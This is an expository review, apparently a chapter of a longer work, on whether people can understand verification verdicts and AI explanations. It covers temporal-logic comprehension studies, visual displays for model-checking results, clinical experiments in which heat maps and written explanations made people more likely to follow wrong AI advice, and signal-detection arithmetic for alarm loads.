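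In the master's thesis *Visual Explanations of Runtime Verification Verdicts*, Mangelaars (2023) replaced the verdict "inconclusive" with "still true" and "still false", depending on what the verdict would be if the trace were already complete. If a pilot has thirty seconds to repeat an instruction and hasn't replied after ten, the verdict is "still false". This is more precise than "inconclusive", but a controller could easily mistake it for a fault, even though the pilot has twenty seconds left.

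In *Fork of Eclipse TRACE4CPS™ for my thesis*, Mangelaars describes a timeline for exploring a verdict. Double-clicking any part of a rule adds a lane showing when that part was true or false. Another lane can show the interval in which the software checked a time limit. A third kind shows only the events that caused a violation, which the software identifies using a formal definition of causality. The display doesn't yet show which part of the rule those events broke.

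Mangelaars tested the new verdicts and causes by generating random rules and traces and checking that the results had the properties they should. These tests are good for finding programming errors, but they don't involve readers, so they don't measure whether people understand the lanes.

### Comparing several runs

Some violations don't appear in any single trace. Suppose a hospital requires that two patients with the same readings receive the same dose, whatever their insurance. Each patient's record could look normal by itself, and only comparing them would show that the doses differed. Computer scientists call a rule about several runs of a system a hyperproperty. Baum and colleagues' fairness rule, which compares real applicants with invented ones, is an example.

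*Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (Horak, Coenen and colleagues, 2021) introduces HyperVis, a display for such violations. It presents the output of a model checker, so its users are engineers who are still designing a system. Without it, they receive a list of values, which was 140 lines long for a small system that shares one resource between two processes.

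HyperVis has five linked views: the rule, a diagram of the system's states, a table of values, a compact timeline and a short written explanation. Each run has its own colour, and pointing at an item in one view highlights the matching items in the others. The software also finds a minimal set of values that caused the violation, and the user can fade or hide everything else. Horak and colleagues tried this on a communication bus, which carries messages between a device's components. Filtering reduced the table of values from 680 columns to one output that differed between the two runs at one moment.

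Six people who knew the field well also took part in feedback sessions. On average, they rated their knowledge of model checking at 4.5 out of 5 and of hyperproperties at 4. Each session was a video call of about an hour that began with a demonstration. The participants then thought aloud while working on three problems. They had to find and fix a faulty transition in a simple drone controller, correct a faulty rule for the same drone, and describe a violation in a larger example with 29 time steps and 50 variables. All six found every violation.

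Sessions like these are useful for improving a display. The participants missed having the state diagram, which was unavailable for the largest example, and two wanted the highlighting on from the start. Most of the experts started with the explanation in words, but one preferred the other views.

Horak and colleagues conclude that the feedback confirms a considerable improvement over working from text. The participants clearly thought so, but none of them attempted the problems from text alone, so the improvement was not measured. The success of all six participants is also weak evidence of reliability. If only 61% of experts could solve all three problems, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all six in a group would succeed. Results from people with this much training also don't show designers how a nurse or a pilot would manage.

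### Common misreadings

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events without time limits. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

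The researchers used answers from 90 students to choose revealing questions. They then tested 57 students from a later year of the same course, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and finally 11 more students, who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and translated English into formulas. These are the shares of wrong answers, with the figures for traces calculated from the errors that Greenman and colleagues classified:

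| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing a rule was much harder than reading one, even for the researchers. The most common mistake when writing rules was leaving out "always", so a rule meant for the whole trace applied only to a single moment.

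The most common mistake in reading concerned "until". The formula "red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought red could stay on forever. Greenman and colleagues didn't test "since", but a similar mistake there could be dangerous. The stricter blood-pressure rule allows a drug increase only if the pressure has not reached its target since a low reading in the last five minutes. A nurse who thought the low reading was optional would believe the controller could increase the drug for a patient whose pressure had never been low.

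Under another formula, whenever a red light is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the one after. Eight people said that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. People who make this mistake may also misread a verdict of "satisfied", which can simply mean that the controller did nothing.

### Deciding whether a rule is safe

Approving a monitor is harder than judging one trace, because the approver has to ask whether any behaviour the rule permits could still cause harm. Siu and colleagues tested this with a game of capture the flag on a grid. A rule restricted the paths a simulated player could take, and 62 participants had to decide whether every permitted path would win, some permitted path would lose, or no path could satisfy the rule. Some participants came from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques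 for specifying and checking systems, but most were members of the public.

The rules were in signal temporal logic, which applies time limits to measurements such as position. Participants saw them as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. On average they got 13.6 of 30 cases right, or 45%. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the full set of cases, so a person who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

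Participants usually recognised when a rule guaranteed a win, but when a rule allowed a losing path, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning path and stopped looking. An approver who stopped after finding one safe path could approve a rule that also allows dangerous ones.

Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were very confident in both their right and wrong answers.

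None of the three formats led to significantly better answers, although participants tended to prefer the text. People may therefore like a display without performing better with it, so designers should be careful with feedback sessions like those for HyperVis.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve the results by having people work through examples. They recruited 55 participants for a similar game where the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". A control group read each rule and answered. Two other groups first had to draw paths that obeyed the rule, either three that won or one that lost. For one of these groups, a runtime monitor checked each path and rejected any that broke the rule.

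| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, feedback from a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50%, so people understood something. Scores were higher than in the earlier experiment partly because there were two possible answers instead of three. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with about 15 people in each group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

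The drawings help to explain the errors. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to follow. Paths that obeyed the rule could also mislead people. When a rule allowed a loss, people who answered wrongly had often drawn paths that obeyed it and won, and had taken these as evidence that the rule was safe. One participant used a better method, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to lose.

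Both experiments used an artificial game with unfamiliar rules and a single session, so their results can't be used to predict how often a trained approver would be wrong. They also tested a harder task than the one a nurse faces after an alarm, because a proof concerns a single trace and already includes the verdict. The closest task in these studies was judging a trace, and people made the fewest mistakes on it. None of the three studies tested whether people can follow a proof tree.

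### When a correct proof misleads

A person can misread a valid proof. One step of the blood-pressure proof is that "low" fails at minute 16, which in logic means only that there was no low reading then. A nurse might think that a sensor had failed, replace it, and leave the dose unchanged. A bare alarm would have been better, because the nurse would at least have realized that the cause was unknown.

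The proof may still count as an explanation even though the nurse misread it, just as a good textbook still explains its subject when one student misunderstands it. The proof also keeps some of its value. A checking program can confirm it, an investigator can read it correctly later, and a colleague can use the definitions to point out the nurse's mistake. But when a feature attribution leaves open how the controller would respond to a change, rereading it more carefully won't settle the question.

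However, validation at the bedside depends on what the nurse understands at the time. A proof that the nurse misreads is no use there as an explanation, so a hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard merely because it is correct. The hospital would need evidence that the staff who receive the proofs can usually say what happened and what they should check. The developer has to test comprehension with those staff and the screen they use, even though one demonstration of a proof's correctness is enough for all users.

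### Training, translation and examples

One response to these problems is to train people better, but short courses may teach people to recognise symbols more than to interpret them. Siu and colleagues cite a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students learning another formal language, Z, recognised its symbols 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Experience seems to help. The researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study made fewer mistakes than the students, and Siu and colleagues also cite work by Vinter, who found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

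Siu and colleagues suggest that practice in breaking rules may be more useful than practice in writing them. Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs involve finding cases that satisfy a requirement but defeat its purpose. Neither group has tried its idea yet.

Translating rules into plain language may help approvers less than expected. The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment removed the symbols but kept the logical structure, and accuracy hardly changed. The main difficulty may be thinking of every behaviour a rule permits, which is just as hard in English. English is also ambiguous. When Greenman and colleagues wrote that a blue light "will turn on", they meant that it would be on now or later, but some students reasonably assumed that it had to be off first.

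Translating a single violation would avoid much of this, because a message such as "Last low reading at minute 12; readings at 16 and 19 not low" doesn't require the nurse to imagine other cases. The choice of words can still matter. Greenman and colleagues found that some students misunderstood "after", which Electrum, a language for modelling systems, used for "at the next step". Results seemed to improve when the researchers changed the word to "next state".

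Examples could help approvers more. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software should find behaviours that only just satisfy the rule and show them to the person checking it. For the five-minute rule, it might show a tenfold increase in dose two minutes after a low reading. An approver who saw that case would probably notice that the rule didn't limit the dose.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing formulas. The software starts with as many as millions of candidate rules. It shows a person example runs of a system, such as a robot that fetches and delivers objects, and asks whether each run is acceptable. After each answer, it discards every rule that disagrees with that answer. The method assumes that the person knows what the system should do. One careless answer could discard the correct rule, and the user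 might not be able to tell from the remaining formula that this had happened.

### Drawing the limits of safe action

In ecological interface design, the operator reads a display instead of a rule. The designer works out the limits within which a system can operate safely and draws them next to the system's current state. In the master's thesis *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, Obolonkova (2025) credits the method to Kim Vicente and the analysis behind it to Jens Rasmussen. Engineers have used that analysis in nuclear power, naval operations and milk pasteurisation.

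Designers can't foresee every situation, so a display built around a fixed list of tasks may be little use in an emergency that isn't on the list. The system's limits still apply in that emergency. The designer therefore describes the system at five levels of abstraction, from its overall purpose down to its physical parts, and maps the important relationships onto shapes and positions on the screen. Operators can then see how close the system is to a limit and which purpose the limit serves, even if nobody has written a procedure for the situation.

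For the blood-pressure controller, the screen could show a timeline on which every low reading starts a green band five minutes long. The band for the reading at minute 12 would end at minute 17, and the increase at minute 20 would fall outside any band. The nurse could see the violation at a glance, along with the old low reading that the proof leaves out and the gap in the record between minutes 16 and 19. Software can compute the bands directly from the meaning of "once in the last five minutes", so the picture would be as exact as the proof.

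The method could also expose a weakness in the rule. A designer who asked what the rule was for would learn that the drug can raise the pressure too far, and would probably draw a safe range for the dose as well. A tenfold increase two minutes after a low reading would fall inside the green band but far outside the safe range, so the nurse would see that something was wrong even though the monitor reported that the controller had complied.

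An ecological display takes much more work than a general one because each system needs a new analysis, whereas WhyMon can produce a table for any rule it can monitor. If the designer draws a limit in the wrong place, every operator who relies on the screen may make the same mistake. A missing reading would also remove a green band that should have been there. Trials in simulated control rooms could test whether operators make better decisions with these displays.

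Learned components are a particular problem because a designer needs quantities with a known meaning. A doctor can mark a limit on a scale of blood pressure or dose, but the activations inside a camera's neural network have no such scale. Obolonkova applied the method to a network that predicts people's occupations from text, using a dashboard that shows imbalances in the data and gaps in the model's reasoning. The designer of such a dashboard has to decide what counts as an imbalance, whereas a blood pressure limit depends on what the patient's body can tolerate.

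## Experiments on judging AI advice from its explanation

Researchers usually test whether explanations help people judge AI advice by giving participants a series of cases and making some of the advice wrong. Some participants see only the advice, and others also see an explanation. For validation, the most important result is whether the explanation helps people reject the wrong advice. Average accuracy isn't enough to show this, because it also rises when people follow correct advice more often.

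### Heat maps and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI predictions and six with them. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

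One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from such a model. The map highlights the patient's bones, whose density is a sign of age, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. This revealed the bias, but some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed the patient with pneumonia.

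Working alone, participants were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps may have recovered about two points of the loss, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible, but even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

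Many participants may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% were unaware that models could be systematically biased. A doctor who doesn't expect bias might look at the highlighted bones and assume that the model has detected something subtle. According to MDedge, the biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, the ability to recognise when a patient does not have a disease. It also reports that the heat maps did little to improve specificity.

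Heat maps may also add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant. The experiment was one of only eight, or 15.7% of those covered, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

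One reason for such results could be that doctors don't use the explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, investigated this in a hospital's simulation suite. Nineteen intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctors could change their prescriptions. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some deliberately dangerous. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

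The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommended doses. The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but with so few doctors, this difference could be due to chance. Their final noradrenaline doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe ones by 0.04, so the doctors seem to have recognised the danger, perhaps from the dose alone.

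Every doctor saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. The explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely probably wouldn't have revealed which advice was unsafe. But the experiment gives a reason to distrust opinion surveys. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and their ratings of the different types were unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

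### Explanations in words

Healthcare Dive also reports that Jabbour and colleagues suggested text might work better than images. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30% of the time. Three radiologists separately rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

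Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The effect was worst when a wrong suggestion came with a mostly correct explanation. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

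The combination of text and heat map was the most useful format, but only when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions. In those cases, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. A hospital can't select these cases in advance, because it doesn't yet know which suggestions are right. Participants' preferences did not match these results. On average they ranked text alone highest and heat maps lowest, and they thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

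*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with 257 medical students in China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, dividing 100 points among the drugs before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a language model. Half the students also saw the model's reasoning. The researchers measured the students' accuracy by the points they gave to the right drug. The advice was right about 73% of the time.

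The explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Accuracy with wrong advice was already low without an explanation, so most of the harm came from the advice itself. Students whose first answer was right had the most to lose. When the AI contradicted them, they kept an average of 35.7 points on the right drug without an explanation but only 21.3 with one.

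Khanna and colleagues also varied the form of the advice. Some students saw a single drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the single-drug group, which was not statistically significant, and by a significant 6.6 points in the two-drug group. The researchers conclude that showing uncertainty makes explanations more harmful. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two effects is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Among students who saw explanations of wrong advice, those shown probabilities were also more accurate than those shown a single drug (11.6% against 7.3%).

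The largest comparison of formats is by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. In one of its two experiments, 623 members of the public looked at photographs of 12 moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction with a confidence score and, depending on their group, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

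| Shown with the photograph | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanation formats that helped people most when the AI was right also hurt them most when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people agree with the AI more often in both cases. If they had helped people tell good advice from bad, the formats with larger gains would have had smaller losses in the last column.

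The written reasons rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written reason was the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, so the reason sounded sensible to people without medical training.

### Experienced doctors

Xu and colleagues found a different pattern among 153 primary care doctors. The doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 photographs without a list of options. On average, the AI was right about 79% of them. Its suggestions raised the doctors' accuracy by 21.5 points, and wrong suggestions barely lowered it, whichever type of explanation came with them. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

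The results don't show that explanations helped these doctors. Those who saw only the prediction improved by 25.8 points, and those who also saw written reasons improved by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. With written reasons, the doctors' confidence did match their accuracy more closely than it had without the AI.

The doctors' apparent resistance to wrong advice is also hard to interpret, because they were right only 11.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestions. A doctor who already has the wrong diagnosis can't lose accuracy by switching to another wrong one. Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same task and found more "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who were right only when the AI was right. But someone can meet this definition without deferring to the AI. With an initial accuracy of 11.5% and two or three wrong suggestions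 each, roughly three-quarters of the doctors would have met it even if they had ignored every wrong suggestion.

A better measure is how often people give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups each saw GPT-4's output in a different format, either a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

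| GPT-4's output | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step arguments were the most accurate, 12.2 points above the control group and 7.2 above the group that saw short answers. They repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as the short-answer group did, which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the arguments helped them notice and correct the model's errors. They seem to have been more accurate mainly because they followed correct advice more often, and partly because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it argued step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a short answer.

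The comparison is less certain because only four diagnoses in the step-by-step format were wrong, and they were not all for the same cases as the wrong short answers. The short answers also averaged 63 words and sometimes included reasons, so the experiment compared more explanation with less rather than with none.

The ranked list was clearly worse at protecting people from errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering others. Doctors often work from such lists themselves, so a familiar format can still be a poor way to present advice.

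### The cost of checking

An explanation can help someone reject wrong advice only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task without it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model, but a doctor still has to read the X-ray to tell whether that area contains pneumonia. Careful doctors will do that anyway, so the heat map helps them little, and less careful doctors will accept the advice without checking it.

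The check must also give different results for right and wrong advice. It takes a second to confirm that the two halves of a mole don't match, but this didn't expose the error because the halves of the harmless mole didn't match either. People also have to recognise a failed check. The heat map over the patient's bones was probably quick to check for a doctor who knew it should have highlighted the lungs, but not for one who didn't know what the colours meant.

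Decision times in the X-ray experiment fit this account. Kayser and colleagues found that participants took an average of 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. If the explanations had offered a shortcut, participants should have become faster or more accurate. With text they took 19% longer and were no more accurate overall, which suggests that they read the explanation as well as examining the X-ray. However, none of these researchers varied how much effort checking took while keeping the task the same, so their results fit the mechanism but are not a direct test of it.

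The mechanism implies that explanations won't necessarily help more with harder decisions. An explanation could save more effort in a difficult case, but if the case is difficult because the evidence is hard to judge, the explanation will be just as hard to judge. For example, a doctor can easily check a written claim that an X-ray shows fluid in the lungs when the fluid is obvious, but when it is barely visible, checking the claim takes the same skill as making the diagnosis.

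The cost of checking can account for explanations that don't help, but not for those that do harm. People who can't check an explanation could simply ignore it. Khanna and colleagues propose that they instead treat a fluent explanation as evidence that the advice is right. In their model, a student's new probability for the recommended drug is

pμw / [pμw + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

Here p is the student's earlier probability for that drug, μ is the AI's accuracy, w is the extra weight the explanation adds, and 4 is the number of other drugs. Without an explanation, w is 1, and a student who had given each drug 20% should raise the recommended one to 73%. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight, the student raises it to about 84%, whether the advice is right or wrong.

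Khanna and colleagues then inferred from the students' answers how accurate they believed the AI to be. When the advice was wrong, this estimate was 75.8% without explanations and 79.2% with them. The students therefore slightly overrated the AI even without explanations, and explanations made them overrate it more.

The model assumes that explanations of wrong advice are, on average, as convincing as explanations of right advice. But the radiologists who rated the explanations for Kayser and colleagues could tell them apart to some extent, because explanations of wrong suggestions usually contained much less correct information. Specialists could find clues in the text that other doctors and students often missed. This makes explanations a less promising substitute for expertise, since the people who most need the AI's help are likely to find its explanations hardest to check.

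### Why the results differ

Some published results are more favourable than these. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports an improvement in accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* does too, but all the advice in its experiment was correct, so participants had no wrong advice to reject. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations. Greater confidence is only an advantage when the answers are right, and in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations made students more certain even when the advice was wrong.

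The experiments that included wrong advice compare as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Share of advice wrong or biased | Effect on judging that advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | 50% | Small gain, not significant |
| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and students | Text | 30% | Worse than with heat maps |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Text | 27% | Worse than with no explanation |
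| Xu and colleagues | Members of the public | Text | 17% | Worse than with no explanation |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care doctors | Text | About 21% | No clear effect |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step text | 20% | About the same as a short answer |

Expertise seems to explain part of the pattern, because text did the clearest harm to students and the public. But training didn't protect the clinicians in the Michigan experiment from biased predictions. Khanna and colleagues also found that competent students with appropriate doubts about their answers lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, 12.4 points. Students whose first answer was wrong lost only 1.3 points, because they had just 4.9 points on the right drug to begin with. The primary care doctors may have looked resilient for the same reason. Experiments can show whether expertise protects people from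 a bad explanation only if they use tasks that experts can usually do without help.

The type of explanation matters more. Text had larger effects than heat maps, whose effects were small and went in both directions. Text may be more persuasive because it turns the evidence into an argument, while people have to interpret a heat map themselves. Other formats can also mislead. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants with and without AI recommendations. They were right 26.2% of the time when they saw wrong recommendations with explanations based on the patient's features, compared with 35.7% when they had no recommendation. This difference combines the effects of the wrong advice and the explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

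The share of wrong advice doesn't explain whether people reject it, as the table makes clear, but it does determine whether explanations raise average accuracy. Suppose that the AI is right with probability a, and that explanations add g points when it is right and cost h points when it is wrong. They raise average accuracy if

a × g > (1 − a) × h

For the medical students, g was 6.3 and h was 4.9, so explanations would help on average if the AI was right more than 44% of the time. For the public with written reasons, g was 4.8 and h was 6.5, so the threshold was 58%. Both AIs were right much more often than that. Explanations can therefore improve overall accuracy in an experiment even though they make people worse at catching the AI's errors.

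This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. In 1,000 decisions like those of the medical students, explanations would produce the equivalent of about 46 more right answers when the AI was right and 13 fewer when it was wrong. If the added mistakes were, on average, more than about 3.5 times as harmful as the avoided ones, the explanations would do more harm than good. That could happen if the AI's errors were mostly about rare, dangerous conditions. A hospital would need to know which errors explanations prevent and which they add.

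Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is very confident. They estimate that this would be worth $2.42 billion a year, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining every recommendation, assuming AI assists 500 million diagnoses a year and each error costs $11,000. The policy would reduce misleading explanations only if the AI was usually less confident when it was wrong, and confident mistakes would still come with persuasive explanations.

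Another proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend this because participants who saw the AI's suggestion first tended to defer to it more. Among primary care doctors given written reasons, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first, although final accuracy was about the same in either order. But explanations still persuaded many of the students in China to move points away from the right drug, even though they always gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Committing first may also make advice less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

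### From explanations of advice to proofs of a verdict

These experiments all concerned decisions about a patient, such as which disease to diagnose or how much of a drug to give. Some of the explanations didn't describe how the AI had decided. In the mole experiment, a neural network made the diagnosis and a language model then wrote reasons for it, so the reasons could be as fluent for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. A monitor that returns proofs can't support a verdict that the record contradicts, because a checking program would reject the proof. The harm that persuasive text did to students and the public is therefore not direct evidence against proofs.

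It is not evidence in their favour either. The participants judged whether the advice suited the case, but a nurse who receives a proof has to judge whether to trust the record and the rule, and then decide what to do about the patient.

The blood-pressure proof should help a nurse confirm that the violation is in the record, because looking up the few chart entries in the proof is easier than searching the whole record. But if the network had lost a low reading, the check would give the same result for a real violation and a false one, much as with the mole's asymmetry.

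A nurse might also take a correct proof of a violation to mean that the patient should have less of the drug. The experiments with text suggest such a mistake is possible, but they can't show how common it would be, because a one-line alarm message is much shorter than GPT-4's arguments and doesn't recommend a dose.

The experiments also differ from a nurse's work in their format. Participants judged one case after another, had to respond to each, and received wrong or biased advice in between a sixth and a half of the cases. This gave them more reason to stay alert than a nurse whose controller is almost always right. A monitor may also be silent for most of a shift and then interrupt other work, so the nurse might not open the proof at all.

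The simulation suite used by Nagendran and colleagues would be a good place to test this. Nurses could look after a mannequin while a controller adjusted its noradrenaline, with one group receiving bare alarms, another short messages and a third full proofs. Some alarms would follow dangerous increases, some a lost reading, and some increases that the patient needed even though they broke the rule. The explanations would have to differ wherever the records differed. The researchers would need to count how often each group stopped the drug when it should have continued, and how often each let a dangerous increase go ahead.

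## Experiments under time limits and in simulated control rooms

Spotting one wrong decision among hundreds of right ones is a signal detection problem. An alarm on a wrong decision is a hit, a wrong decision that raises no alarm is a miss, and an alarm on a right decision is a false alarm. If wrong decisions are rare, false alarms usually outnumber hits, and somebody has to read the explanation that comes with each false alarm.

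### Fifty-one alarms an hour

In another invented case, a nurse at a central desk supervises the blood-pressure controllers of 50 patients. Each controller decides every three minutes whether to change the dose, which makes 1,000 decisions an hour. On average, one of them would harm the patient. The monitor catches 95% of harmful decisions and raises false alarms about 5% of the sound ones. An average hour looks like this:

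| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions (1) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sound decisions (999) | 49.95 | 949.05 |

The nurse gets about 51 alarms an hour, and about 2% of them are real. Even if the nurse did nothing else, that would leave only about 70 seconds for each explanation.

Proofs don't remove these false alarms, because a proof can be valid even when the patient needs the drug or the network has lost a reading. The nurse could therefore receive 51 valid proofs in an hour, 50 of them about sound decisions, and would have to check the patient and the chart to find the other one.

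Many monitors have an adjustable threshold. An engineer who raises it gets fewer false alarms but more misses. Signal detection theory has a measure of how well a monitor separates harmful decisions from sound ones:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here h is the share of harmful decisions that trigger an alarm, and f is the share of sound decisions that do. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For 95% and 5%, d′ is about 3.3. If the monitor's scores for harmful and sound decisions follow bell curves of equal width, d′ stays the same wherever the engineer puts the threshold. The possible settings then include these:

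| False-alarm rate | Harmful decisions caught | Alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real | Time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 51 | 2% | 70 seconds |
| 1% | 83% | 11 | 8% | 5.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 58% | 1.6 | 37% | 38 minutes |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% spares the nurse 40 false alarms an hour, but the monitor misses one more harmful decision every eight or nine hours. The hospital would have to decide whether avoiding about 340 false alarms is worth one more miss.

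The nurse is a second detector with a separate d′. A useful explanation raises that d′, while one that makes the nurse act on more alarms, real and false alike, only moves the nurse's threshold. If the hospital keeps the 5% setting and wants the nurse to act on 90% of real alarms, with at least half of all interventions justified, the nurse has to dismiss more than 98% of the false alarms. That requires a d′ of about 3.4.

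### Alarms that have to wait

Alarms also bunch together, so a small cut in reading time can greatly shorten the delay before the nurse opens an alarm. If 51 alarms an hour arrive at random and each takes exactly a minute to check, the nurse can keep up, but the average alarm waits about 2.8 minutes. If each check takes 30 seconds, the average wait is 11 seconds.

The acceptable delay depends on what the operator can still do. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. When a power line overloads, for instance, the grid operator has to act before the heat expands the line so much that it disconnects automatically. If the line will disconnect in ten minutes and a remedy takes eight to work, the operator has two minutes to read the alarm,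 check it and choose.

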